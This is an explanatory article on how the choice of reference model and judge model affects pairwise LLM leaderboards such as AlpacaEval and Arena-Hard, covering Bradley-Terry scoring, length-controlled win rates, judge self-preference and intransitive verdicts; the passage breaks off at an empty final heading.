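# How the choice of reference output and judge model distorts pairwise alignment leaderboards

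## How a pairwise leaderboard turns verdicts into a ranking

A pairwise leaderboard ranks language models by how often their answers beat another model's answers to the same prompts. Developers and researchers use these leaderboards to track alignment in the narrow, practical sense of how well a model follows instructions and gives answers people like. Most automatic leaderboards use two other models, a reference and a judge, to produce each score. The reference, also called the anchor or baseline, is a fixed model whose answers are compared with those of each candidate (each model being ranked). The judge is a language model that reads the two answers and picks the better one. The leaderboard's operator chooses both the reference and the judge, and a different choice can change the ranking even if the candidates' answers stay the same.

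### Why answers meet in pairs

Many benchmarks have an answer key. A short program can mark MMLU, for instance, because its questions are multiple-choice. A request for a cover letter or a small browser game has no key, because many quite different answers can be good. Marks out of ten for such answers are meaningful only if everyone who gives them uses the same scale. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng et al., 2024) describes a website of the same name where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The site uses pairs because it is hard to hold a large crowd to one grading rubric, whereas anyone can say which of two answers they prefer.

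Human votes are slow and expensive to collect, so researchers started using strong language models to compare outputs instead. Chiang and colleagues found that, on small samples of votes, GPT-4 agreed with expert raters (Berkeley graduate students who looked up the facts) in 76% to 81% of cases, while the experts agreed with each other in 79% to 90%. These rates are close, but an average agreement rate does not show whether the remaining errors all favor the same kind of answer.

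A fixed reference also reduces the number of model pairings a leaderboard has to run. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) ran all 231 pairings among 22 models in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*. Using one of those models as the reference for the rest would require only 21.

### One evaluation from prompt to rank

Arena-Hard, a benchmark from UC Berkeley, is a convenient example because *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) documents each stage. The researchers started with 200,000 questions that users typed into Chatbot Arena and sorted them into more than 4,000 topics. A language model then scored each question on seven criteria, such as specificity and complexity. Two questions from each of 250 high-scoring topics made up the final 500 prompts, most of them technical problems.

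The candidate and the reference each answer all 500 prompts. In this first version, the reference was GPT-4-0314, the March 2023 release of OpenAI's GPT-4, and the judge was the later GPT-4 Turbo. For each prompt, the judge receives the user's question, the two answers and instructions for comparing them. Arena-Hard's instructions tell the judge to work out its own answer first and then choose one of five labels, from "A is much better" through "about equal" to "B is much better". AlpacaEval, another widely used leaderboard, has a shorter judge prompt. It labels the answers m and M and asks the judge to reply with only the identifier of the one that is best from a human perspective. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) used this prompt in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* and recorded the probability that the judge assigned to each identifier, so their verdicts were numbers between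 0 and 1 instead of wins and losses.

Judges often favour an answer because of its position in the prompt. Xu and colleagues had GPT-3.5-Turbo compare three models in pairs on each AlpacaEval prompt. Swapping the order of the answers flipped at least one of the three preferences on more than 96% of the prompts. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences flipped much less often. The usual remedy, the position swap, is to judge each pair twice, with the answers in opposite order, and average the verdicts. A judge that always picks the first answer then produces a tie. For Arena-Hard, the swap means 1,000 judgments per candidate.

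The win rate is the share of prompts on which the judge prefers the candidate, with a tie counting as half a win. Suppose a candidate wins on 280 of the 500 prompts, ties on 40 and loses on 180. Its win rate is (280 + 20) / 500, or 60%. The reference scores 50% by construction, and the leaderboard ranks candidates by win rate. Arena-Hard also uses its five labels to penalize a heavy defeat more than a narrow one.

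Some of the ranking is due to chance. To estimate how much, Li and colleagues bootstrapped their judgments, resampling them at random 100 times and recomputing the scores each time. In the middle of the table, the 95% intervals extended two to three points either side of the score, so the order of Claude 3 Haiku (41.5%) and Llama 3 70B (41.1%) means very little. The judge's own randomness mattered less, as three complete runs for one GPT-3.5 model gave 23.05%, 22.93% and 22.75%.

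### From win rates to strengths

A win rate describes a candidate only in relation to one opponent. To put all models on a common scale, most leaderboards use the Bradley-Terry model, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind. It gives each system i a single number, its strength s_i, and assumes that

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(s_j − s_i)).

Write p for this probability. Rearranging gives p / (1 − p) = exp(s_i − s_j), and taking logarithms gives

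ln(p / (1 − p)) = s_i − s_j.

The left-hand side is the log-odds of a win, so an observed win rate gives an estimate of the difference between two strengths. For the candidate with a 60% win rate, the odds are 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5 and the estimated difference is ln 1.5, about 0.41. Because the formula depends only on differences, one strength can be set to zero. On a leaderboard with a fixed reference, the reference's strength is the natural choice.

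Many leaderboards report Elo points, the unit of chess ratings, instead of raw strengths. The Elo formula has the same form but different constants: P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_j − R_i)/400)), where R is the rating. Setting the two formulas equal gives R_i − R_j = (400 / ln 10) × (s_i − s_j), or roughly 174 points per unit of strength. A 60% win rate therefore corresponds to a lead of about 70 Elo points. The table applies both conversions to some of the scores Li and colleagues published in April 2024.

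| Model | Win rate against GPT-4-0314 | Strength gap | Elo points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 82.6% | +1.56 | +271 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 60.4% | +0.42 | +73 |
| GPT-4-0314 (reference) | 50.0% | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 41.1% | −0.36 | −63 |
| Tulu 2 DPO 70B | 15.0% | −1.73 | −301 |

Equal increases in win rate don't correspond to equal increases in strength. Raising a win rate from 50% to 60% takes 0.41 units of strength, while raising it from 85% to 95% takes 1.21, about three times as much. The strengths also imply win rates for pairs of models that were never compared directly. Claude 3 Opus is 0.78 units stronger than Llama 3 70B, which implies that it would win 69% of direct comparisons. The risk in this method is that the leaderboard can rank the two without testing that prediction.

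If every candidate has been compared only with the reference, the Bradley-Terry fit converts the win rates to another scale and leaves the candidates in the same order. When models have been compared with many different opponents, the fit finds the strengths that make all the recorded verdicts together most probable. The research group LMSYS, which ran Chatbot Arena in its early years, switched to this method in December 2023. Until then it had updated Elo ratings, the kind used in chess, after every vote, which gave recent votes more weight. *Chatbot Arena* (2023), LMSYS's blog post on the change, argues that the order of the votes should not matter because most language models stay the same from one vote to the next.

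### When no single set of strengths fits

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that verdicts are transitive. If A beats B and B beats C, then A must beat C, by a margin that follows from the other two margins. Verdicts that break this rule are intransitive, and the violation can be hard or soft.

Hard intransitivity is a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, which no ranking can reproduce. Xu and colleagues found one among 20 models on AlpacaEval's prompts. Averaged over all the prompts, Qwen1.5-72B-Chat beat Yi-34B-Chat, Yi-34B-Chat beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5-72B-Chat. The cycle appeared only when they put the answers in random order and asked the judge once per prompt. When they judged each pair in both orders and repeated the calls, they found no cycles in the averaged results.

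In the soft kind, an ordering still exists, but the margins do not add up. With GPT-4-Turbo as judge, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o tied at 50%, and GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time. Two equally strong models should do equally well against a third, so GPT-4-Turbo should also have beaten Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, but it did so 72% of the time. The mismatch is 0.19 in strength, or about 33 Elo points. A leaderboard that uses GPT-4o as the reference will therefore show the two OpenAI models tied, while one that uses Claude 3 Opus will put GPT-4-Turbo four percentage points ahead. A single case like this could still be sampling noise, since the standard error of the mismatch is roughly 0.13 if we treat the verdicts on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts as independent coin flips.

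### Checking a ranking against human votes

Open-ended questions have no answer key, so researchers validate an automatic leaderboard by comparing its ranking with one based on human judgements, usually Chatbot Arena's. Chatbot Arena started at Berkeley in 2023, later became LMArena, and was renamed Arena in January 2026, according to its blog. Arena's *FAQ* states that it computes its rankings with a Bradley-Terry fit and counts only votes cast before the models' names appear. Arena now also sells evaluations to model developers and other companies, which Constantin (2026) reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* bring in annualised revenue of 100 million dollars.

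Chatbot Arena is an imperfect yardstick. Chiang and colleagues acknowledged that its voters are probably mostly hobbyists and researchers, and that their votes measure helpfulness but not safety. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that a few large developers could test many variants in private and publish only the best score. Many of these researchers work at Cohere, a developer with its own models on the site.

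Kendall's tau and Spearman's correlation both measure how well two rankings agree. Kendall's tau is the share of model pairs that both rankings order the same way minus the share they order differently. It runs from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones. Spearman's correlation uses the models' positions instead. For n models, it equals 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If one list ranks four models A, B, C, D and another ranks them B, A, C, D, five of the six pairs agree, so tau is (5 − 1) / 6, or 0.67. The squared rank differences sum to 2, so Spearman's correlation is 1 − 12/60, or 0.80. The two scales are easy to mix up, and papers often report Spearman's correlation, which tends to be higher.

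In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024), Li, Chiang and colleagues compared Arena-Hard's ranking of 20 models with Chatbot Arena's and reported a Spearman correlation of 93.2% and a Kendall's tau of 80.0%. Twenty models form 190 pairs, so a tau of 0.80 means the two rankings disagreed on about 19 of them. MT-Bench, an older benchmark that also relies on a judge model, reached a Spearman correlation of 89.9% in the same comparison. Neither statistic accounts for uncertainty. Li and colleagues then used a measure that counts only pairs that both rankings could separate with 95% confidence, adding a point where the rankings agreed and subtracting one where they disagreed. Arena-Hard scored 90.9% on this measure and MT-Bench 26.6%. A benchmark can therefore correlate highly with Chatbot Arena over a wide range of models and still be unable to rank close competitors.

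### What preference optimisation has to do with it

Alignment research usually produces close competitors. Much of it concerns preference optimisation, a family of methods that train a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and the other rejected by a person or another model. The best known is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. DPO raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the model from before this training. Its training objective is itself a Bradley-Terry formula, with these changes in log-probability as the strengths. Later variants alter the objective. For example, SimPO, which Meng and colleagues introduced in 2024, doesn't use the frozen copy.

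The inventors of a new variant need a score for open-ended answers to show that it works. Don-Yehiya and colleagues list the DPO and SimPO papers among the many that compared models with a single reference. In one such comparison, the April 2024 Arena-Hard table, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 scored 12.6%, and Snorkel-Mistral-PairRM-DPO, which its developers made by applying DPO to that model, scored 20.7%. The difference is 0.59 units of strength, or about 103 Elo points. How much of it can be credited to the training depends on whether the gap would remain with a different reference or judge.

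### Three places where distortion can enter

A ranking can go wrong because of the reference, the judge, or a link between either of them and a particular candidate.

If the candidates' answers and the judge stay fixed, changing the reference model would not change the ranking as long as verdicts were perfectly transitive and prompts were unlimited. Soft intransitivity can change the ranking. So can a shortage of useful prompts, because a reference that beats every candidate on most prompts leaves few on which the candidates' results differ.

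Changing the judge can alter the ranking even when the reference stays the same. When Li and colleagues replaced GPT-4 Turbo with Claude 3 Opus as the judge, agreement with Chatbot Arena, on the confidence measure described above, fell from 89.1% to 66.7%. GPT-4-0613 lost 7 points and dropped below a GPT-3.5 model.

The same experiment offers some evidence that a judge may favour models from its own developer, since Anthropic's three Claude 3 candidates gained between 11 and 17 points under the Claude judge. But Yi-34B-Chat and Starling-LM-7B-beta, which come from other developers, gained 22 points or more. Li and colleagues noticed that Claude 3 Opus rarely rated one answer much better than another and was often lenient about small errors, which raises the scores of weak candidates from any developer. They still listed self-bias as a possible problem.

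The judge and candidate may be the same model or belong to the same series, or one may have been trained on the other's outputs. The reference model can be related to a candidate in the same ways, and on AlpacaEval one GPT-4 model serves as both reference and judge. The bias these links can cause is harder to detect than a badly chosen reference, because a judge that unfairly favours related models can produce the same win rate as one that correctly finds them better. Distinguishing the two cases requires a measure of quality that doesn't depend on the judge, such as human votes or problems whose answers a program can check.

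## AlpacaEval: one GPT-4 model as both reference and judge

AlpacaEval has used the same model as both judge and reference since January 2024. Researchers at Stanford University released the benchmark in 2023 as a cheap test for models still in development. Its 805 prompts, mostly simple English requests, come from five earlier collections.

### From text-davinci-003 to GPT-4 Preview

In AlpacaEval 1.0, the reference was text-davinci-003, one of OpenAI's InstructGPT models, and the default judge was GPT-4. Strong candidates had little room to score higher. In that version's README, GPT-4 beats the reference on 95.3% of prompts, Claude on 88.4% and ChatGPT on 86.1%.

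The maintainers replaced both models on 3 January 2024. In AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4 Preview (11/06), the November 2023 release of GPT-4 Turbo, writes the reference answers and judges candidates' answers against them. According to AlpacaEval's later README, the maintainers wanted a harder reference, closer to the state of the art, and a judge that cost about half as much as GPT-4. A candidate's score on a prompt is the probability that the judge assigns to its label. The toolkit puts the two answers in random order and queries the judge once, without repeating the comparison in the opposite order. Scores fell steeply under the new pair, from 95.3% to 23.6% for GPT-4 and from 26.5% to 2.6% for Alpaca 7B, an early Stanford model.

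The reference model answers the 805 prompts only once, and the toolkit stores its answers, but the judge must evaluate every new candidate. So when OpenAI shut down text-davinci-003 on 4 January 2024, the day after the switch, anyone could still use its stored answers as the reference. Losing a judge is more serious because new candidates then need a different one, as users of version 2.0 found in 2026.

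To validate the judges, the maintainers collected four human annotations for each of about 650 examples. GPT-4 agreed with the majority of annotators 69.2% of the time, and a single annotator agreed with the majority of the others 65.7% of the time. The maintainers concede that such checks don't establish whether a win rate against a reference is a good way to evaluate models.

### How the length-controlled win rate works

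In the same annotations, a rule that always picks the longer answer agreed with the human majority 62.2% of the time, not far behind GPT-4. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed that candidates could exploit the preference for longer answers. GPT-4 Preview had a win rate of 64.3% against its own ordinary answers when told to answer in as much detail as possible, and 22.9% when told to be concise.

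Their correction, the default score since March 2024, estimates what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long. It starts from a logistic regression that predicts the judge's verdict. For candidate m, reference r and prompt x,

P(judge prefers m) = logistic( (θ_m − θ_r) + φ_m · tanh(Δ/σ) + (ψ_m − ψ_r) · γ_x ),

where logistic(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). The first term depends only on which two models are competing. The second is the length term: Δ is the candidate's answer length minus the reference's, σ is the standard deviation of these differences, and φ_m measures how much length helps this candidate. The tanh function flattens out, so each further paragraph counts for less. In the third term, γ_x describes how hard the prompt is for a candidate facing this reference, and the ψ coefficients allow that difficulty to affect some models more than others.

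Dubois and colleagues first estimate the 805 prompt difficulties from all the models on the leaderboard together. They then keep these fixed and fit the remaining coefficients for each candidate separately, so that a new entry doesn't change the other models' scores. Finally, they set the length term to zero, compute the predicted probability of a win on each prompt and average the results.

This example leaves out the prompt term and uses a candidate with a model term of −0.4 and a length coefficient of 0.6. When the candidate's answer is one standard deviation longer than the reference's, the length term is 0.6 × tanh(1), or 0.46. The regression then predicts a win with probability logistic(−0.4 + 0.46), or 51%. With the length term set to zero, the probability is logistic(−0.4), or 40%.

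When the reference is compared with itself, the two θs cancel, the length difference is zero, and the two ψs cancel, so its score is logistic(0), or exactly 50%. This holds however much the judge overrates the reference, so the 50% is no evidence that the judge rates its own answers fairly.

The correction raised GPT-4-0613, whose answers were little more than half as long as the reference's, from 15.8% to 30.2% and moved it up 20 places. It lowered a DPO-trained Mistral model from Snorkel, which submitted the best of 16 attempts at each answer, from 34.9% to 30.0% and moved it down eight places. The reference model now scored 51.6% when instructed to be verbose and 41.9% when instructed to be concise. The Spearman correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98 over 38 models, but this improvement is uncertain because the bootstrap p-value was 0.07.

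Dubois and colleagues also had to make the length correction harder to game. They cut GPT-4's answers down to a few characters, except where the full answer was much better than the reference's and about as long. The regression treated the losses as an effect of length, which raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. A penalty on large values of φ_m reduced this to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw score.

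Changes in length that aren't meant to game the score can also move it. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), a version of Llama 3 8B trained to obey length limits had a length-controlled win rate between 23% and 29%, depending on the length requested. A model that has to write less will also leave things out, and a regression on length can't fully separate the effect of length from the effect of missing content.

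Length control adjusts only the average. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) points out that it changes no individual verdict, so the judge's wrong verdicts stay wrong. The standard error that the toolkit prints beside the adjusted score is also easy to misread because, according to *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026), it reflects only the fit of the regression. In that paper's experiments, it never exceeded 0.26 points, while the sampling error of the raw win rate reached 1.9.

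Length control also doesn't correct the judge's other biases, including those toward lists and toward answers similar to its own. θ_m captures everything apart from length that distinguishes a candidate across all prompts, whether it reflects quality or the judge's bias.

### The maintainers' warning and their test with other judges

AlpacaEval's README warns that the judge may favour models fine-tuned on its outputs. The leaderboard page carried a similar notice about models fine-tuned on the outputs of GPT-4 or Claude.

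Version 1.0 came with results from several judges, all with text-davinci-003 as the reference. When Claude replaced GPT-4 as judge, GPT-4's lead over Claude shrank from 6.9 points to 1.2. Some of this was to be expected, because every score moved closer to 50% with Claude as judge. But Claude's lead over ChatGPT grew from 2.3 points to 8.1, which a general shift towards 50% can't explain. The maintainers cited the difference between the two leaderboards as a sign that judges prefer models similar to themselves. Using ChatGPT as judge produced larger changes lower down the leaderboard. A model from AlpacaFarm, the project AlpacaEval grew out of, rose from 41.2% to 60.2%, which put it ahead of the reference. But ChatGPT was a weak judge that agreed with the human majority only 60% of the time.

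For version 2.0, Dubois and colleagues compared three judges on five models. One of the five, GPT-4 Preview, was always the reference, so it scored 50% with every judge. Each row of the table gives one judge's length-controlled scores for the other four models.

| Judge | Claude 3 Opus | Mistral Large | GPT-4-0613 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Preview | 40.4% | 32.7% | 30.2% | 19.3% |
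| Claude 3 Opus | 43.3% | 28.2% | 20.5% | 16.7% |
| Mistral Large | 47.5% | 45.5% | 34.3% | 28.9% |

All three judges produce the same order. Claude 3 Opus prefers GPT-4 Preview's answers to its own, so self-judging alone can't explain the reference's first place. The maintainers took the result as a reason not to correct for judges' bias toward their own outputs. They added that fine-tuning on the judge's outputs didn't seem to raise win rates much. Later experiments tested this claim on models fine-tuned that way.

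The margins between models depend on the judge, even though the order did not change. Claude 3 Opus leads Mistral Large by 7.7 points when GPT-4 Preview judges, by 15.1 when Claude 3 Opus judges, and by 2.0 when Mistral Large judges. Compared with GPT-4 Preview, each of the other two judges shifted the gap in its own favour. The order held because these five models are far apart. On the full leaderboard, only 0.4 points separated OpenAI's GPT-4-0314 (35.3%) from Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet (34.9%), and shifts as large as those between judges could easily have swapped them.

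### When favouring the reference changes the order

It seems natural to object that a judge which likes its own answers must distort a ranking built on comparisons with those answers. Whether it does depends on who else benefits. Write s_i for the strength of candidate i and s_ref for that of the reference, as in the Bradley-Terry model. Let b be the undeserved bonus that the judge gives the reference, and c_i the bonus that it gives candidate i for resembling the judge. Then

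log-odds of a win for i = s_i − s_ref − b + c_i.

Subtracting the same expression for another candidate j leaves

(s_i − s_j) + (c_i − c_j).

The bonus b and the strength of the reference both cancel out. A common bonus lowers every candidate's score without changing their order. The order changes only if the weaker candidate's extra bonus is larger than the stronger candidate's real lead.

Suppose b is 0.4, or about 70 Elo points.

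| Candidate | s_i − s_ref | c_i | Log-odds | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to the reference | 0 | 0 | −0.4 | 40% |
| Slightly better | 0.2 | 0 | −0.2 | 45% |
| Equal, but resembles the judge | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 50% |

The first two candidates are in the right order. The third is no better than the first, yet it ranks above the second. The reference, with its automatic 50%, also ranks one place too high, above a candidate that is better by 0.2. A developer checking whether a new model has overtaken GPT-4 Preview should therefore worry about b, while one comparing two training methods should worry about c_i.

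Choosing an unrelated reference would remove b but not any c_i, because those bonuses come from the judge. Only a different judge can remove them, and it may have its own preferences. We also can't determine b from the leaderboard because it always appears together with s_ref, so a strong reference and an overrated one produce the same scores.

The three-judge test roughly indicates which kind of bonus is at work. When Claude 3 Opus replaces GPT-4 Preview as judge, the log-odds rise by 0.12 for Claude 3 Opus and fall by 0.21 for Mistral Large, 0.18 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 0.52 for GPT-4-0613. If the judges differed only in b, every candidate would shift by the same amount, so the judges evidently disagree about particular candidates. GPT-4-0613, an OpenAI model, loses the most when the OpenAI judge is replaced. Family preference would produce this pattern, but so would unbiased disagreement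 about the quality of its outputs.

The argument is limited because it assumes that each candidate's strength relative to the reference is the same on every prompt. Real models are better at some tasks than others, and a win rate is an average of probabilities, not of log-odds. Suppose that half the prompts are about coding and half about writing. Candidate A is 1.0 stronger than the reference at coding and 1.1 weaker at writing, while candidate B equals the reference at both. No candidate gets a bonus of its own, so every c_i is zero.

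| Bonus to the reference | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0% | 50.0% |
| 0.8 on writing prompts only | 43.1% | 40.5% |
| 0.8 on coding prompts only | 40.0% | 40.5% |
| 0.4 on all prompts | 41.4% | 40.1% |

Without a bonus B is ahead, but a bonus on the writing prompts puts A ahead. A was already losing most of those prompts, so its win rate on them drops by only 12 points, while B's drops by 19. The last row is a problem for the simple argument, because it shows that even a uniform bonus can swap two candidates if one is much more uneven than the other. These reversals require candidates that are close overall but have different strengths, as many models on a leaderboard do. Length control doesn't prevent them, because it also averages probabilities over the prompts.

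### AlpacaEval in 2025 and 2026

Klu's *What is AlpacaEval?*, a software vendor's guide, dates the last update of the official AlpacaEval leaderboard to 27 December 2024. By then, a fine-tuned version of Google's small Gemma 2 9B had a length-controlled win rate of 76.7%, far above GPT-4o's 57.5% in July of that year. The highest score, 86.5%, belonged to NullModel, an entry designed to show that the benchmark can be gamed.

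Researchers still use the prompts and the scoring code, mainly to compare preference optimisation methods. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) calls it standard practice to use GPT-4 Preview as both reference and judge. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) uses the same model in both roles, and *ξ-DPO* (2026), which proposes another variant of DPO, uses GPT-4 Turbo for both. Within such a paper, all the candidates usually start from the same base model, so b matters much less than whether one training method makes answers resemble the judge's more than another does.

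OpenAI no longer offers the judge model, GPT-4 Preview, through its standard service. Its *Deprecations* page lists the model twice, with shutdown dates of 26 March and 23 October 2026. The stored reference answers remain available, but nobody can use that service to add a candidate to the old leaderboard and get a comparable verdict.

Some papers change the judge or the reference. *Rewarding Better Thinking for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) reports AlpacaEval 2.0 scores with GPT-4.1 as judge, and *S-SPPO* (2026) gives two sets of results, one judged by GPT-4 and one by GPT-4 Turbo. *Less Data, Better Alignment* (2026) goes back to text-davinci-003 as the reference. All three papers report a length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval's prompts, but their scores aren't directly comparable.

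*Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, from November 2026, is unusually explicit about this. It uses GPT-4o as the judge, as one of the two references and as the teacher of the candidates, so b and c_i could both affect its scores. The paper warns that these scores can't be compared with those on the public leaderboard or in other papers, and that the often-quoted correlation of 0.98 with Chatbot Arena applies only to the default judge and reference.

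A change of set-up can reverse a paper's main finding. *LSC-DPO* (2026) reports an Arena-Hard re-evaluation of models that SimPO's developers had released. GPT-4.1 was the judge because GPT-4 Preview was no longer available. Every model trained with preference optimisation scored below the supervised baseline, in contrast to the results on AlpacaEval 2. The prompts also differed, so the change of judge may not fully explain the reversal. OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o as well, on 14 January 2027.

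Judges with downloadable weights avoid this problem, since anyone can keep a copy. *JudgeArena* (Lushtaku, Kargi et al., 2026) presents a toolkit that runs AlpacaEval and similar benchmarks with any judge the user chooses. With Google's open Gemma 4 31B as judge, Alibaba's small Qwen3.5-9B scored 78%, beating GPT-4 Preview's stored answers on most prompts. AlpacaEval's maintainers chose those answers as the reference in 2024 to make the benchmark challenging.

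## Twenty references on AlpacaEval: what intransitive verdicts do to the order

AlpacaEval's leaderboard uses one reference at a time, so it can't show how another would have ranked the same candidates. Xu and colleagues at University College London and the UK AI Security Institute tried 20 references. They chose models that appear on both AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena, from Vicuna 13B to GPT-4o, and had GPT-4-Turbo compare every pair on all 805 prompts. The judge, which AlpacaEval lists as GPT-4 Preview, was also one of the 20 candidates. It judged each pair of answers four times, twice in each order, for a total of about 612,000 verdicts. Each model could then serve as the reference for a ranking of the whole group.

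Only four of the 20 models had the same rank in every list. On average, two lists agreed on 61% of positions. Xu and colleagues attribute the differences to intransitive verdicts. They conclude that rankings with a fixed reference are unreliable, and recommend tournaments among all the models instead.

The rankings may differ less than the 61% suggests. Swapping two neighbours changes two positions, so four separate swaps are enough to reduce the agreement between two lists of 20 to 60%. Those lists would still order 186 of the 190 pairs the same way, for a Kendall's tau of 0.96.

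### Two measures of intransitivity

Xu and colleagues measured intransitivity on three models at a time. Their first measure, the percentage of non-transitive cases, is the share of prompts on which the three pairwise verdicts fit no ordering of the models, even with ties allowed. Each verdict is a win, a tie or a loss, and an average preference between 0.475 and 0.525 counts as a tie. Of the 27 possible combinations of three verdicts, 14 fit no ordering.

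Suppose that on one prompt the judge prefers A to B with probability 0.80 and B to C with probability 0.80, but prefers A to C with probability only 0.50. Transitivity requires A to beat C, but the two tie, so the prompt counts as non-transitive. If the last probability were 0.60, A would win and the prompt would count as transitive, even though 0.60 is low given the other two preferences.

The second measure, the soft non-transitivity deviation, can register that difference. It uses the Bradley-Terry model to predict each verdict from the other two. In the example, the log-odds of A against C should be ln 4 + ln 4 = ln 16, a win probability of 0.94. Working backwards from the observed tie between A and C, A should beat B with probability only 0.20, and B should beat C with probability 0.20. The Jensen-Shannon divergence then measures how far each observed probability p is from its prediction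 q:

JSD(p, q) = H((p + q)/2) − (H(p) + H(q))/2, where H(x) = −x ln x − (1 − x) ln(1 − x).

It is zero when p and q are equal and can't exceed ln 2, or 0.69. Here it is 0.193 for A against B, 0.193 for B against C and 0.134 for A against C. The deviation is their average, 0.173. If 0.60 replaces 0.50, the deviation falls to 0.128, while the first measure goes from a violation to none.

Both measures can also penalise a judge whose ordering is clear. Preferences of 0.52 for A over B, 0.52 for B over C and 0.54 for A over C fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly, but the first measure treats them as two ties and a win and counts a violation. If the judge is 99% sure of all three preferences, the order is again clear, but the soft deviation is 0.13. This is because 99% preferences for A over B and for B over C imply an even stronger preference for A over C.

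### Verdicts on single prompts

Xu and colleagues examined four sets of three models more closely, adding GPT-3.5-Turbo as a second judge. The table gives the percentage of non-transitive prompts for each set, with and without the tie band.

| Models A, B and C | GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-4-Turbo, no tie band | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-3.5-Turbo, no tie band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Qwen1.5-72B, Mistral-7B (far apart) | 3.98% | 0.25% | 21.37% | 1.12% |
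| GPT-4o, Qwen1.5-72B, Claude 3 Sonnet (B and C close) | 5.96% | 1.24% | 22.48% | 0.25% |
| Yi-34B, Qwen1.5-72B, Mistral-7B (A and B close) | 3.98% | 0.99% | 22.86% | 1.86% |
| Qwen1.5-72B, Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-4-0314 (all close) | 8.45% | 2.86% | 20.87% | 1.99% |

With GPT-4-Turbo as judge, the number of non-transitive prompts rose from 32 to 68 out of 805 as the models got closer in performance, and the soft deviation rose from 0.112 to 0.143. The same pattern appeared across all possible triples of the 20 models. With GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge, more than a fifth of prompts were non-transitive whichever models were compared, and the soft deviation stayed near 0.26.

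Without the tie band, most of these violations disappear. GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts are still intransitive on 2 to 23 prompts per set, and GPT-3.5-Turbo's on 2 to 16. Similar models still produce more violations, but the contrast between the two judges is gone. A judge that picked at random for each pair would produce a cycle on 25% of prompts, so both judges are far from random by this measure.

GPT-3.5-Turbo's low figure does not mean that it judges well. Xu and colleagues suspect that averaging over both orders cancels its position bias but leaves other fixed biases, such as a preference for long answers or for one of the two labels. A judge that always picked the longer answer would never produce a cycle, even if the answers it picked were bad.

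### Position bias and shifting criteria

To find out how much position bias contributes to these violations, Xu and colleagues separated out the prompts on which the judge kept all three preferences when the answers changed places. For the three close models, GPT-4-Turbo did so on 217 of the 805 prompts, and only one of those had a violation (0.5%). The other 67 violations were among the remaining 588 prompts (11%). Across all triples, the more the judge's preferences changed with the order of the answers, the more often they were intransitive.

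This is consistent with position bias causing the cycles but doesn't prove it. When two answers are about equally good, their quality gives the judge little basis for choosing, so order effects and cycles both become more likely.

Xu and colleagues propose a second cause, because a few violations remain where the order of the outputs made no difference. They think the judge applies different criteria to different pairs. It might prefer A to B for accuracy, B to C for brevity and C to A for tone, which would produce a cycle without any position bias. The explanation is plausible, but in the set of close models only one prompt supports it.

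Swapping positions reduced GPT-4-Turbo's non-transitive cases by 17% to 44% compared with using a random order for each verdict. The reduction was smallest for the close models. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, swapping slightly increased the number of non-transitive cases.

Averaging a judge's scores over both answer orders can leave either a preference or a tie. If a judge favours an answer at 0.9 in one order and 0.6 in the other, the average of 0.75 preserves a real preference and removes some noise. If it gives the same answer 0.95 in first place and 0.05 in second, the average is 0.5 and the pair becomes a tie. GPT-3.5-Turbo produced many such ties, and 12 of the 14 non-transitive patterns contain at least one. Swapping the order is still the right way to stop position from deciding a win rate, but it can't create a preference if the judge has none.

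### Explanations, checklists and permission to tie

Xu and colleagues also tried to make GPT-4-Turbo more consistent by changing its instructions. Under AlpacaEval's standard instructions, the judge gives only a label. Some alternatives used chain-of-thought prompting, where the judge writes a short explanation before choosing. Others added a checklist of yes-or-no questions that GPT-4-Turbo had written for each prompt, or allowed the judge to declare a tie. The table shows how many of the 805 prompts fell into each category for the three close models.

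| Instructions | All three preferences survive a swap | Non-transitive | Non-transitive, no tie band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 217 | 68 | 23 |
| Label only, checklist | 227 | 64 | 23 |
| Explanation | 301 | 153 | 47 |
| Explanation, checklist | 268 | 177 | 52 |
| Explanation, ties allowed | 210 | 144 | 92 |
| Explanation, checklist, ties allowed | 181 | 193 | 139 |

Asking for an explanation made the judge less sensitive to position but more than doubled the number of non-transitive prompts. Xu and colleagues suggest that the explanation brings out the judge's shifting criteria. The form of the verdicts may also contribute to the increase. Once the judge has argued for one answer, it probably assigns nearly all the probability to that answer's label. Two opposite verdicts then average almost exactly 0.5, which creates more ties for the first measure to count.

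The checklist alone helped slightly, lowering the count from 68 prompts to 64. Allowing ties made the results worse in most comparisons. Without the tie band, it raised the count from 47 to 92, and from 52 to 139 with a checklist. With the band, the count fell from 153 to 144 in one case and rose from 177 to 193 in the other.

### What a new reference can reorder

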